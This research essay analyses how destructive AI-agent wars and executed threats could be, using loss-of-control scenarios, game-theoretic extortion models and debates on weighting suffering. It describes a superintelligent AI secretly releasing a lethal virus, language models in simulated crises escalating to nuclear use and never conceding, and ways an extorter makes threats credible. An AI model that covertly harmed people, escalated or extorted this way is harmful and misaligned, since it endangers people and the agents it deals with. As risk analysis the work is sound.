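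Knowing what weapons can do may help more than curve-fitting in estimating how destructive a war could be. Clare and Martin think that technology limited the destructiveness of war in the 19th century. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but nobody then had the means to threaten humanity as a whole. Given nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI, they found no strong technological reason why a war today would have to stop short of extinction. Even so, a war could be enormous and still fall far short of extinction. They cite forecasters who gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons went off, an estimate Clare and Martin thought too high. On a similar question, forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2%.

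### Estimates for conflicts that involve AI

Researchers have rarely put numbers on the damage from AI-related conflict. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and found 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. In one, an AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, both sides mobilise AI-directed forces, and skirmishes become common. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $5.5 trillion, the average of two existing estimates for a US–China conflict over Taiwan. One is about $1 trillion, a 1% fall in world GDP, and the other is about $10 trillion, a 10% fall. Both estimates include disrupted trade but not the direct costs of the fighting.

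In another scenario, a superintelligent AI secretly releases a lethal virus. Stix and colleagues assumed that it would kill 25% to 35% of the world's 8 billion people and valued each life at $50,000, which gives a loss of $100 trillion to $140 trillion, with a midpoint of $120 trillion. They estimated the loss from human extinction at $543.5 trillion by averaging the world's total wealth with an older estimate that used the same value per life.

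On these estimates, extinction costs about 100 times as much as the Taiwan conflict, so a 1% chance that the conflict led to extinction would double its expected cost. But the extinction estimate of $543.5 trillion is less than five years of world GDP, which is far too low for anyone who values the people who would otherwise have lived later. The pandemic estimate depends almost entirely on valuing each life at $50,000. At $500,000, the pandemic would cost more than twice what Stix and colleagues give for extinction.

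One scenario is a clash between states that rely on AI, and the other is an AI system's attack on people, so neither is quite a war between AI agents. Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely either scenario is.

Small wars may matter mainly because they can escalate into larger ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model the chance of escalation as the product of four factors: how often small wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often nobody defuses the pressure. They think AI could worsen several of these factors, for instance by leaving leaders less time to decide. They reject the assumption that small wars matter far less than great-power conflict, but they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size, and take the direct damage of war as given.

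Losses could be much larger if AI agents compete for resources in space. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that failed bargaining between AI systems could lead to extinction or worse. Even without that outcome, it could put at risk "a significant fraction of the cosmic endowment", meaning the resources civilisation could ever reach. Torges says this could happen if agents destroy resources in costly conflicts or if they fail to realise mutual gains. Because the second is a forgone gain, the argument supports the view that the stakes of bargaining are high, but it doesn't show that conflict accounts for most of them.

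In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, another report for the Center, Samuel Martin rates war as the biggest threat from human misuse of advanced AI. One of his scenarios is a "60-Second War" over Taiwan that does more damage than a nuclear war. He based the ratings on what he calls initial intuition and judgement.

### From human wars to wars between AI agents

Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared battle deaths from one year to the next in conflicts between 1946 and 2008, and found that the largest wars became large by escalating. Deaths could rise tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year, about as often as they fell by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

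Escalation is hard for a human state because it has to build new capacity and take resources from civilians. AI agents that control factories and can copy themselves might escalate much faster. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of great-power war during the Cold War partly to direct communication and to leaders having hours to decide, and AI could eliminate those hours. But wars between states often end in a settlement once the fighting shows who is likely to win, and fast agents might learn that sooner.

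Two other limits on human wars might also fail in wars between AI agents. Clare and Martin discuss a suggestion by the political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that enormous wars become too complex to manage. Clare and Martin weren't fully convinced that these limits hold even for human wars. AI agents may have no public to answer to, and they would probably be better than people at logistics.

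New weapons could raise the damage, but how much depends on whom they hurt. Samuel Martin's report lists engineered pathogens and cyberattacks as the most worrying in the near term, followed by drone swarms and automated command, and then by nanoweapons and orbital weapons. Because a pathogen can't damage a data centre, two AI agents at war would have little use for one except to hurt each other's human owners or allies, although they would also have less to fear from its spread.

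#### Offence and defence

The damage also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents that only want to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A commenter gave perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving such agents unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This estimate assumes a total loss if attackers have the advantage and no loss otherwise.

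Defenders who can hold territory can't necessarily protect what is on it. They had the advantage on the Western Front for years, yet the First World War still killed about 15 million people. Nuclear weapons are very effective at destroying cities, even though they are poorly suited to capturing them. The size of the loss from conflict depends mainly on how well agents can protect valuable things from an enemy who no longer hopes to capture them.

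A civilisation spread over many star systems would be much harder to wipe out than one on a single planet. One speculative exception is vacuum decay, also mentioned in the comments on Carlsmith's talk. This hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger it, even one with very few resources could destroy everything.

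#### Destruction and capture

Wars also move resources from losers to winners, and a winner has good reason to keep captured data centres intact. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 50 units of resources. Alice wins a war that destroys 5 of Bob's units and takes the other 45. An evaluator who thinks Alice and Bob use resources equally well would count a loss of 5. One who thinks Alice's use is a tenth as valuable as Bob's would count a loss of 45.5. If Alice's use is worth nothing, all the value is lost even though 95% of the resources survive.

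A quick, one-sided war might do little physical damage and still be as bad as extinction, if the winner cares about nothing worthwhile. It could also be an improvement, if the winner would use the resources better than the loser. Estimates of lost output don't capture either possibility, because they measure how much an economy produces, not whose purposes it serves.

#### Confining the damage

Capable agents would have reasons to keep a war small. A commenter under Clare and Martin's article pointed out that a weapon twice as accurate needs only an eighth of the explosive force to be equally lethal. The commenter expected precise weapons to make future wars less destructive. Agents could also agree to settle a dispute with a simulated war, as Clifton suggested, or fight a limited war and then resume negotiating.

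Torges is not reassured by the possibility that a war might stay limited. Highly destructive weapons might leave nothing to bargain over after the first exchange, and agents that had made irrevocable commitments might be unable to accept a compromise. Restraint is also easiest when both sides expect to survive. In a war between Alice and Bob, Bob has some reason to spare the data centres if he expects to keep half of them, but very little if he expects Alice to take them all.

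## How threats turn resources into harm

Threats that are carried out, unlike wars that only destroy things, can push value below zero. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill give an example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether moral agreement or trade could lead to a very good future. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she goes ahead, she uses some of her own resources to cause suffering. Alice doesn't have to be cruel to do this, and she would rather have spent the resources on herself.

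### The stages of a threat

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses a simpler game. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about money. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
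| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice withdraws | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

The demand by itself leaves both with $10,000. Bob can work out that if he refuses, Alice will do better by withdrawing than by pressing the button, so he has no reason to pay. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches the same result in a more general model. A threat extracts nothing if the threatener would lose by carrying it out and can't commit to doing so.

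So Alice has to commit herself. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes four ways a threatener can be believable: bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. For example, if Alice would forfeit $600 by backing down, she would have $9,400 if she withdrew and $9,500 if she pressed the button.

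Then Bob replies. If he is certain that Alice will press the button, he keeps $9,000 by paying and nothing by refusing. If he is unsure, he should pay whenever he thinks the chance that she will press it is above 10%, because refusing is then worth less than $9,000 on average. That threshold would be 0.1% if she had demanded $10 and 90% if she had demanded $9,000.

If Bob refuses Alice's demand, she either withdraws the threat or carries it out. A fully binding commitment to the threat makes Bob likely to give in, but it also prevents Alice from withdrawing, so the harm is certain if he refuses.

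In this version, Bob can't end up with less than nothing. Suppose instead that Alice threatens to spend her $500 on having animals mistreated, and that Bob would mind this as much as losing $40,000. Zero now stands for a world with nothing good or bad in it. If Alice carries out the threat, the outcome is worth −$30,000 to Bob and −$20,500 in total.

Extortion can be hard to tell apart from ordinary bargaining. In Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a threat must leave a victim who gives in worse off than the default, and carrying it out must leave the threatener worse off than both the default and backing down. Whether a demand counts as extortion therefore depends on the default. If Alice says she will stop supplying Bob with electricity unless he pays more, people could disagree about whether the default is that she supplies it. The default here is the no-interaction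 point, so Alice's button is a threat and her electricity is something she can offer or withhold.

### When threats fail

In *Randomization of Promises and Threats*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that people have to carry out a promise if it works, but a threat if it fails. He wrote, "A successful threat is one that is not carried out." Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to deliver the excess. Someone who threatens to blow both parties up, when threatening discomfort would have been enough, usually loses nothing extra, because the other side complies.

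Threats do direct damage only when they fail. Bob might refuse, for example, because he didn't hear the threat, had already bound himself to refuse, or minds the harm less than Alice thinks. Let P be the chance that he refuses, and suppose Alice has fully committed herself to carrying out the threat. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worthwhile for her if P is below two-thirds.

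If P is 10%, Alice's expected gain is $850. Bob's expected loss is $1,900, with $900 from payments and $1,000 from the button. More than half of his expected loss comes from the 10% of threats that fail.

The expected harm from a threat is the chance that the threatener carries it out multiplied by the harm done. In the version with animals, harm accounts for more of Bob's expected loss than payments do once more than about 2.4% of threats fail. If he minded the harm as much as losing $1 million, one failure in a thousand would be enough. So the fact that threats are very rarely carried out is reassuring only if the harm is also limited.

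Schelling thought the risk of failure gave threateners a reason to be moderate. Bob should pay if the chance of losing everything is above 10%, so Alice doesn't need to threaten him with certain loss. She could commit to a lottery with slightly more than a 10% chance of setting off the button. In Schelling's general formula, the chance has to exceed 1/(1 + X), where X is how much worse off the target would be if the threat were carried out than if they complied, divided by how much they would gain by defying it safely. Here X is $9,000 divided by $1,000, or 9, so the chance has to exceed 1/10.

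If Bob refuses anyway, his expected loss from the lottery is about $1,000 instead of $10,000. But the smaller threat is also worth making in more situations, because Alice now loses only about $50 on average when Bob refuses. She profits unless more than about 95% of her threats fail.

Alice's own losses are her only reason for restraint, since she doesn't count Bob's. In a nuclear crisis, both sides have a strong reason to be careful because both would suffer if either carried out its threat. But an agent that threatens to make other beings suffer might lose only the resources it uses to do so. Schelling also assumed in this model that larger threats are no more likely to work than smaller ones, as long as they are large enough to work at all. If some targets are harder to sway than others, a larger threat will work on more of them, and Alice has to weigh that against what she would lose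 if the threat failed.

Threats can also cause harm by accident. Schelling imagined a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. The car might crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply. To force someone to act, a threatener often has to start the harm, or at least create a risk of it, before getting an answer. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) warns of a similar danger with systems that retaliate automatically. Such systems make a threat perfectly credible, but a false alarm would trigger retaliation just as surely as an attack would.

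Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each turn, they announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any, even when losing.

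Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a random accident built into the simulation escalated a less extreme choice. The models had nothing real to lose, so the games are weak evidence of how often AI agents would carry out threats in practice. But a threatener may rely on the target to give in when resisting would be worse for it, and these models didn't give in under those conditions.

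### Causing harm or withholding good

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop doing something he values. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less worried about these threats. They think a threatener can generally get more leverage, for the same personal sacrifice, by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold a compensating amount of good. They add that people currently have far fewer legal remedies when someone threatens to withhold large amounts of good from them.

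Schelling observed that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds and a threat when it fails. Threatening harm can therefore be more profitable than withholding help until someone pays for it, even when harm costs as much to produce as help. Suppose Alice could spend $500 to make animals either better or worse off, but by default would do neither. Bob values the improvement at $5,000, and values preventing the harm at the same amount. If Alice offers to help the animals for $1,000, she makes $500 when Bob accepts and nothing when he refuses. If she threatens to hurt them unless he pays $1,000, she makes $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he refuses. If he is equally likely to refuse either way, she does better on average with the threat as long as that chance is below one half.

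The argument is weaker for destruction, because destroying valuable things often takes far fewer resources than building them. The button in Baumann's game destroys $20 of Bob's money for every dollar it costs Alice. Suppose Bob's holdings are worth 90 units and Alice could destroy half of them by spending one unit. For a threat to cause harm to be equally bad for Bob, she would need a way to cause 45 units' worth of harm with one unit.

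But Alice can't destroy more than Bob has, and he can defend what he has. She could cause harm on her own territory, where he may be unable to stop her, and keep adding to it as long as she had resources. So causing harm is likely to be the stronger threat against a target that is well defended or has little to lose, while destruction is likely to be stronger against one with many fragile things. Moorhouse and MacAskill's view is therefore most plausible if defence is strong in the future. If threateners mostly choose destruction, executed threats will waste a lot of value but won't push the outcome below zero.

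### Losses when nobody carries out a threat

When Bob pays Alice $1,000, the total stays at $20,000. An impartial evaluator might still count this as a loss if Alice uses the money less well than Bob would have. If she uses it a tenth as well, the transfer loses $900 of value. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to threaten anyone. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A target that gives up 10% of its remaining resources at each demand would have less than half left after seven demands.

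Giving in to a threat can also cause losses beyond the demand itself. According to Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in encourages others to make threats, whereas agreeing to a fair trade encourages others to offer trades.

These losses don't support the asymmetry claim as it stands, because surrender involves no harm or destruction. If every threat succeeded, threats would cause no conflict losses, but the most ruthless agents could still end up with nearly everything. Someone who thinks this would be a catastrophe has a reason to prevent threats, but that reason is separate from the asymmetry claim.

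Potential targets may also spend resources on defence long before anyone threatens them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that they might prepare counterthreats, form alliances, or build up assets that are useless to an extortionist, such as knowledge instead of money. If Bob were sure that Alice would threaten him and P were 10%, he would benefit from paying up to $1,900 to prevent the threat, nearly twice what she would demand. Measures that protect everyone would suffer from free-riding, because each agent would prefer others to pay for them. Preparations for retaliation can also look just like preparations for extortion.

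Like peacetime arms, defences that agents would build anyway lower the no-interaction point and aren't part of the conflict loss.

### What limits the threat share

The threat share, f, is the fraction of all resources that agents spend carrying out threats. It depends on how often they make threats, how often they carry them out, and how much they spend each time. Pressing the button uses $500 of the $20,000 that Alice and Bob own between them, or 2.5%. If one pair of agents in ten faced a threat like this, and one threat in ten failed and was carried out, f would be 0.025%.

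A small f can still mean a lot of damage, because the button destroys 20 times what it costs. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if agents used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats, and a unit of harm counted as much as a unit of good, the future would lose two percentage points of its value. One point is the good those resources could have done, and the other is the harm, which would be a larger loss if harm were given more weight.

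The threatener's own losses are one limit on f. If the button cost Alice $5,000, she would profit only if fewer than one in six threats failed. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that extortion also works well only if carrying out the threat would hurt the target more than the threatener. Slantchev argues that this comparison is irrelevant. In his version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States would lose 10 from war and the Soviet Union only 5, but the Soviets still back down because they lose only 2 by doing so. Slantchev seems to be right, provided the threat is credible. Bob compares what he would lose by refusing with what he would lose by paying, and Alice's losses affect only whether she would make the threat and carry it out.

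#### Retaliation

Counterthreats increase what an extorter loses when a threat fails. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, a failed threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. This lowers the failure rate above which she stops making threats from about 67% to 29%.

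If P were 10%, though, Alice would still expect to gain $650, so the counterthreat wouldn't stop her. It would only raise the damage from a failed threat from $10,500 to $13,500. Weak deterrents can therefore make failed threats more harmful without reducing the number of threats.

#### Refusal

Refusing to pay may work better than retaliation, but mostly if nearly everyone does it. Suppose some targets always refuse, the rest always pay, and Alice can't tell them apart. If 10% refuse, she threatens everyone and carries out a tenth of her threats. If 60% refuse, she still profits slightly, so she threatens everyone and carries out six times as many. If 70% refuse, she loses money on average and stops. So as refusal becomes more common, f could rise a long way before it falls to zero.

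Better prediction might prevent this, because Alice could leave the refusers alone. According to a footnote in Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats*, agents that could predict each other perfectly would in principle never need to carry out a threat. The threatener would know in advance whether the target would give in. But a commenter replied that an agent could commit to a threat and deliberately avoid finding out whether the target had committed to refuse. Two such agents could make incompatible commitments, and Alice would then have to press the button.

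#### Law and shared values

Baumann suggests that laws against extortion may do more than anything else to prevent it today. A legal penalty reduces the threatener's expected gain. If P is 10%, a 50% chance of a $2,000 fine would make Alice's threat unprofitable. But this works only if courts can catch and punish the threatener, and an AI agent might be too powerful for any court to punish or might operate where there are no courts. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that groups with different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would be stable.

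Shared values might help where laws don't reach. Suppose Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them. If she cared about them too, carrying out the threat would also hurt her, and if other powerful agents cared about them, they might punish her. Surrogate goals would reduce the harm from executed threats.

#### The lack of estimates

Almost no public estimates of f exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer 1% as an illustration, and they say they haven't looked into threats in much depth despite the subject's importance. They say public writing is scarce partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, so researchers are reluctant to share their work widely. *Research priorities for preventing threats* includes among its open questions whether serious threats are likely at all, and how much of the expected harm would come from extortion and how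 much from retaliation. The Center on Long-Term Risk also gave no figure when it made threats a priority in 2019.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, MacAskill writes that partial moral agreement combined with trade is enough to bring the future's expected value comfortably above 1% of what it could be. But he makes this estimate while "putting s-risks to the side (a big caveat!)", so it excludes the most harmful executed threats.

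## How heavily harm counts against good

The 1% illustration in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a two-point loss only if harm and good count equally. If harm counts 100 times as much as good, spending 1% of all resources on the worst possible threats makes the future worse than nothing.

Let the best possible use of all resources be worth 1. The harm weight, k, is how much bad a unit of resources can create at worst, relative to the good the same unit can create at best. If agents spend a share f of everything on the worst threats and put the rest to the best possible use, they create 1 − f of good and kf of bad. The value of the future is then

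V = 1 − (1 + k)f,

which falls to zero when f = 1/(1 + k).

| Harm weight (k) | Value at f = 0.1% | Value at f = 1% | Value at f = 10% | Threat share at which value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.89 | −0.1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.899 | −0.01 | −9.1 | 0.99% |

With k at 1, a 1% threat share is no worse than leaving 2% of all resources idle. If missed deals will waste a tenth of the future's potential, executed threats would be the bigger problem only if the threat share, f, were above 5%. With k at 100, a threat share of about 0.1% would be enough. So executed threats give the asymmetry claim much support only if harm weighs far more than good, or if agents use a large share of their resources to cause harm.

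The harm weight, k, also limits how bad a conflict can get. The earlier comparison of wars and missed deals included a conflict outcome of −100, at which one war for every 200 missed deals was enough to make conflict the bigger problem. With k at 100, agents could reach −100 only by spending everything they had on harm. If k were 1, the worst they could reach is −1, and wars would have to be at least a third as common as missed deals for conflict to be the bigger problem.

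The formula optimistically assumes that agents put all their other resources to the best possible use. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. If the other resources achieve only 10% of their potential and k is 1, a threat share of 9.1% brings the total to zero, compared with 50% if they achieve all of it. But in that future, a 1% threat share lowers the total by only about one percentage point, while 90 points are lost for other reasons. If better agreements could recover even a small part of those 90 points, the forgone gains would be larger than the harm from threats.

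The formula also assumes the worst possible harm, and a threatener may need much less than that to get what it wants.

Two things could make k large. Suffering might matter more than an equal amount of happiness, which is a moral claim. Or a unit of resources might be able to produce more suffering than happiness, which is an empirical claim. The two factors multiply, so if suffering matters ten times as much as happiness and the same resources can produce ten times as much of it, k is 100.

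### Moral reasons to give suffering more weight

Classical utilitarianism weighs pleasure and pain equally, so k is 1 if equal amounts of each take the same resources to produce. Weak negative utilitarianism gives pain more weight but holds that enough pleasure can make up for it, so k is higher but still finite. Classical negative utilitarianism, a view associated with Karl Popper, counts only suffering. Lexical views do count happiness, but hold that no amount of it can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity. On either of these last two views, k is effectively infinite, and a single sufficiently cruel threat is enough to make the future bad overall.

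The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* defends giving suffering priority. It argues that someone in agony needs help urgently, but nobody is deprived if a happy being never exists. It also argues that if pleasure can outweigh pain, it must in principle be right to torture some beings for the enjoyment of others. Finally, it argues that some beings say nothing could compensate for their suffering, so anyone who calls the total of happiness and suffering satisfactory has to overrule them.

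One can accept some of this without accepting a high k. Someone might think torture for entertainment is wrong because it violates the victim's rights, regardless of how the pleasures and pains add up. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes an intermediate position held by the philosopher Clark Wolf, who thinks that happiness has value of its own but can't cancel out suffering.

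#### An argument for a lexical view

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical view from two premises that many people find plausible:

- Some number of lives of constant torture would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many excellent lives one adds to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living alongside them makes the world worse, even if those lives are only just below the line.

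Suppose Alice wants to create a trillion blissful lives and one tortured life. By the second premise, some number of barely bad lives, N, would outweigh the trillion blissful ones. The first premise implies that one tortured life is worse than N barely bad lives. Suppose that, under this premise, ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than N barely bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times N barely bad lives, which contradicts the premise. So the one tortured life outweighs the trillion blissful lives, and the same argument works for any number of blissful lives.

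The argument also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to it. Mogensen thinks we could plausibly give up the first assumption, but shows that even without it, some larger number of tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness.

Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion. He thinks its greatest problem is that it seems to make human extinction desirable, since a long future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. One could avoid this by setting the threshold for a tortured life so high that perhaps nobody will ever cross it. But Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ expected future people, so each person's chance of crossing it would have to be extraordinarily small. Executed threats make it even harder to keep the chance that low, because a threatener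 who knows the target's threshold has a reason to cross it.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that a lexical view about happiness and suffering leaves open how bad other things are, so killing everyone might be as bad as the suffering it prevented. It adds that humanity might abolish suffering or reduce it among wild animals, and that sentient life might evolve again after extinction and fare worse. These replies weaken the objection, but several depend on optimism about the future or on further moral claims.

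#### Ways to avoid the conclusion

Those who reject the first premise have to accept that enough barely bad lives would be worse than billions of lives of agony. Many people find this hard to believe, but rejecting the premise allows k to be finite. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends a similar utilitarian view, that enough tiny discomforts can be worse than one person's torture.

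Rejecting the second premise means accepting that some lives are good enough to justify any number of barely bad ones. Mogensen describes one such theory, lexical total utilitarianism, which scores each life twice, once for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and once for more trivial pleasures and pains. In its simplest version, the trivial score only breaks ties. Enough deeply good lives could then outweigh a tortured one, so k would be finite again for harms of that kind.

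Lexical views also have trouble with risk. If any chance of a tortured life matters more than any amount of happiness, someone deciding whether to go for a walk should work out which choice makes torture less likely anywhere in the world. Ignoring very small chances avoids this, but then someone could accept a million negligible risks one at a time and end up almost certain to cause a tortured life. Michael Huemer has argued that lexical views can't handle risk without absurd results. Mogensen sets this objection aside because his first premise is lexical, so anyone who finds the objection decisive would already reject that premise.

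Even a lexical view doesn't imply that AI conflict should come first, because disease, farming and accidents can also cause extreme suffering. It would come first only if threats caused more such suffering than these do, or were easier to prevent.

Intuitions about cruelty may also be a poor guide to k. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child, and points out that leaving doesn't reduce the child's suffering. When he imagines the child living in a distant country, where a rescue would destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness is too small to justify leaving the child to suffer. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the child's suffering is far from the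 worst possible, and that destroying a city involves other harms besides lost happiness.

The same confusion could easily arise with executed threats, where someone hurts a victim to pressure a third party. This seems so bad partly because it wrongs the victim. That is a good reason not to build agents that make such threats, but it doesn't show that the suffering itself weighs 100 times as much as happiness.

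### Whether suffering is cheaper to produce

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagined matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy and matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit, which he called hedonium and dolorium. By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient "by symmetry". If they are, and pleasure and pain matter equally, k is 1.

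This may seem wrong because the worst pains people know seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. An animal that dies loses all its future chances to reproduce, while a single act of sex gains it only one, so the pain of a deadly injury may well be stronger than the pleasure of an orgasm. But designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy that imbalance, and Shulman saw no problem with the idea of pleasures much more intense than any we know.

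Knutsson (2017) objects that the comparison has no clear meaning until someone says what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He likens it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could define a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might not suffer especially badly in any sense that matters. Knutsson (2016) had earlier made the related argument that, without a common scale for happiness and suffering, it isn't clear what it means for a moral theory to give them equal weight, or to give suffering more.

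If Knutsson is right, k can't be split neatly into a moral part and an empirical part. An evaluator could still ask directly how much of the best future they would give up to prevent some amount of the worst harm. But the answer would be a single judgement covering both parts, and Shulman's symmetry argument would be of little help in making it.

Knutsson also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The most efficient pleasure machine might produce a huge number of mild pleasures, so producing pleasure and producing pain could be equally efficient even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure. That difference in intensity wouldn't matter to classical utilitarians, who care only about the total, but it could be decisive on a lexical view, where the intensity of suffering is what counts.

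The efficiency figures also leave out the resources needed to design and build the hardware. Pain machines could be easier to build than pleasure machines even if both ran equally well. That difference would matter to a threatener, particularly if it had to act before anyone had reached the limits of technology. Someone who wanted to create as much good as possible would have more time to improve their methods.

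The Center for Reducing Suffering asks why anyone should expect pleasure and suffering to be symmetrical. On some Epicurean views, nothing feels better than being completely undisturbed, so pleasure has a limit that suffering lacks. Evolution may also have biased people in both directions, by exaggerating their idea of how bad pain can be and by giving them a strong attachment to existence that makes them too willing to believe happiness can justify suffering. If future minds have to compete as animals did, intense suffering might remain useful as a motivator.

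This last argument matters for how much suffering there will be in general, but less for k, which compares the worst and best that agents could produce if they tried. Shulman's symmetry seems a reasonable starting point when so little is known about either limit, but it is weak evidence. It gives no particular reason to expect k to be 100, though it doesn't rule that out.

### When good has an upper limit

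The formula for V treats each extra unit of good as worth as much as the one before. *No easy eutopia*, an earlier essay in the same series as *Convergence and Compromise*, also considers bounded views, on which there is a limit to how good the future can be. These views are appealing because, on a view that is linear in resources, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future across the reachable universe, and otherwise extinction, would be better than a guaranteed utopia in the solar system.

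In one of the essay's examples, a utopia around a single star achieves half the upper limit on value, and civilisation could spread to 10²² stars. If g is the amount of good, measured in star systems, a simple curve that fits this example is g/(1 + g). One star system is then worth 0.5, 99 are worth 0.99, and all 10²² are worth very nearly 1.

How executed threats affect this value depends on how one combines good and bad. One method is to value them separately and add the results. If harm follows the same curve downwards, a single star system of suffering is worth −0.5, so a threat share of one part in 10²² would halve the value of the future. A 1% share would reduce it to about zero, because the good and the bad would both be almost at their limits.

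*No easy eutopia* argues that a lower limit on a world's value is implausible. In a world already close to the limit, adding a vast amount of suffering would make almost no difference, so it could be worth doing for a little extra happiness. If each star system of suffering instead counts −0.5, however many there are, a 1% threat share would make the future worth about −5 × 10¹⁹.

The other method subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the curve to the difference. With k at 1, a 1% threat share leaves a net good equal to 98% of the stars, where the curve is so close to its upper limit that almost no value is lost. With k at 100, the future is nearly perfect at a threat share of 0.98%, but at 1% its value is far below zero if there is no lower limit. *No easy eutopia* calls this "scale tipping" and counts it against the method, because such a small change in the balance of good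 and bad shouldn't make such a large difference.

The value of the future at a 1% threat share therefore varies enormously between views. In the table, k is the rate at which good makes up for bad on a small scale.

| View | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Upper limit only, good and bad combined first | almost 1 | far below zero |
| Equal upper and lower limits, good and bad valued separately | about 0 | about 0 |
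| Upper limit only, good and bad valued separately | far below zero | far below zero |

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about futures in which a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats. A mostly great future, meaning one worth more than half as much as the best feasible one, seems likely only if value has an upper limit, good and bad are combined before that limit is applied, and harm doesn't weigh very heavily. If value is linear and harm doesn't weigh heavily, such a future is uncertain, mainly because groups with different linear values may find little to trade. If harm weighs heavily, or if good has an upper limit and is valued separately from bad, a mostly great future is unlikely.

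An upper limit on good also makes forgone gains smaller. Suppose missed deals left half of the 10²² stars empty. On the curve above, this would lower the value of the future by only about one part in 10²², because the remaining stars would still bring it almost to the limit. So if good has an upper limit, harm doesn't, and one values them separately, this strongly supports two of the asymmetry claim's premises, that harm weighs heavily and that the forgone gains are modest. This is probably the best non-lexical case for the claim.

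Such a view has its own problems. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the view is linear in practice. To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference humanity makes. But then the view can rank one option above an alternative that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value and more likely to reach some.

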